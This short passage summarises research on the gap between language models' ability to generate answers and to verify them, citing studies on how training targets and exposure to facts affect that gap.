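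A model can improve at answering without improving at judging. Chen and colleagues found that training small models only to write better solutions barely improved their ability to verify their own, and sometimes made it worse, while training them to verify made them much better at judging. Davidson and colleagues found that the gap for a fact first opens and then closes as a model sees that fact more often. Whether the gap grows depends on what the model is trained to do and how much training it has had, so a trend measured across one set of models may not hold for another.
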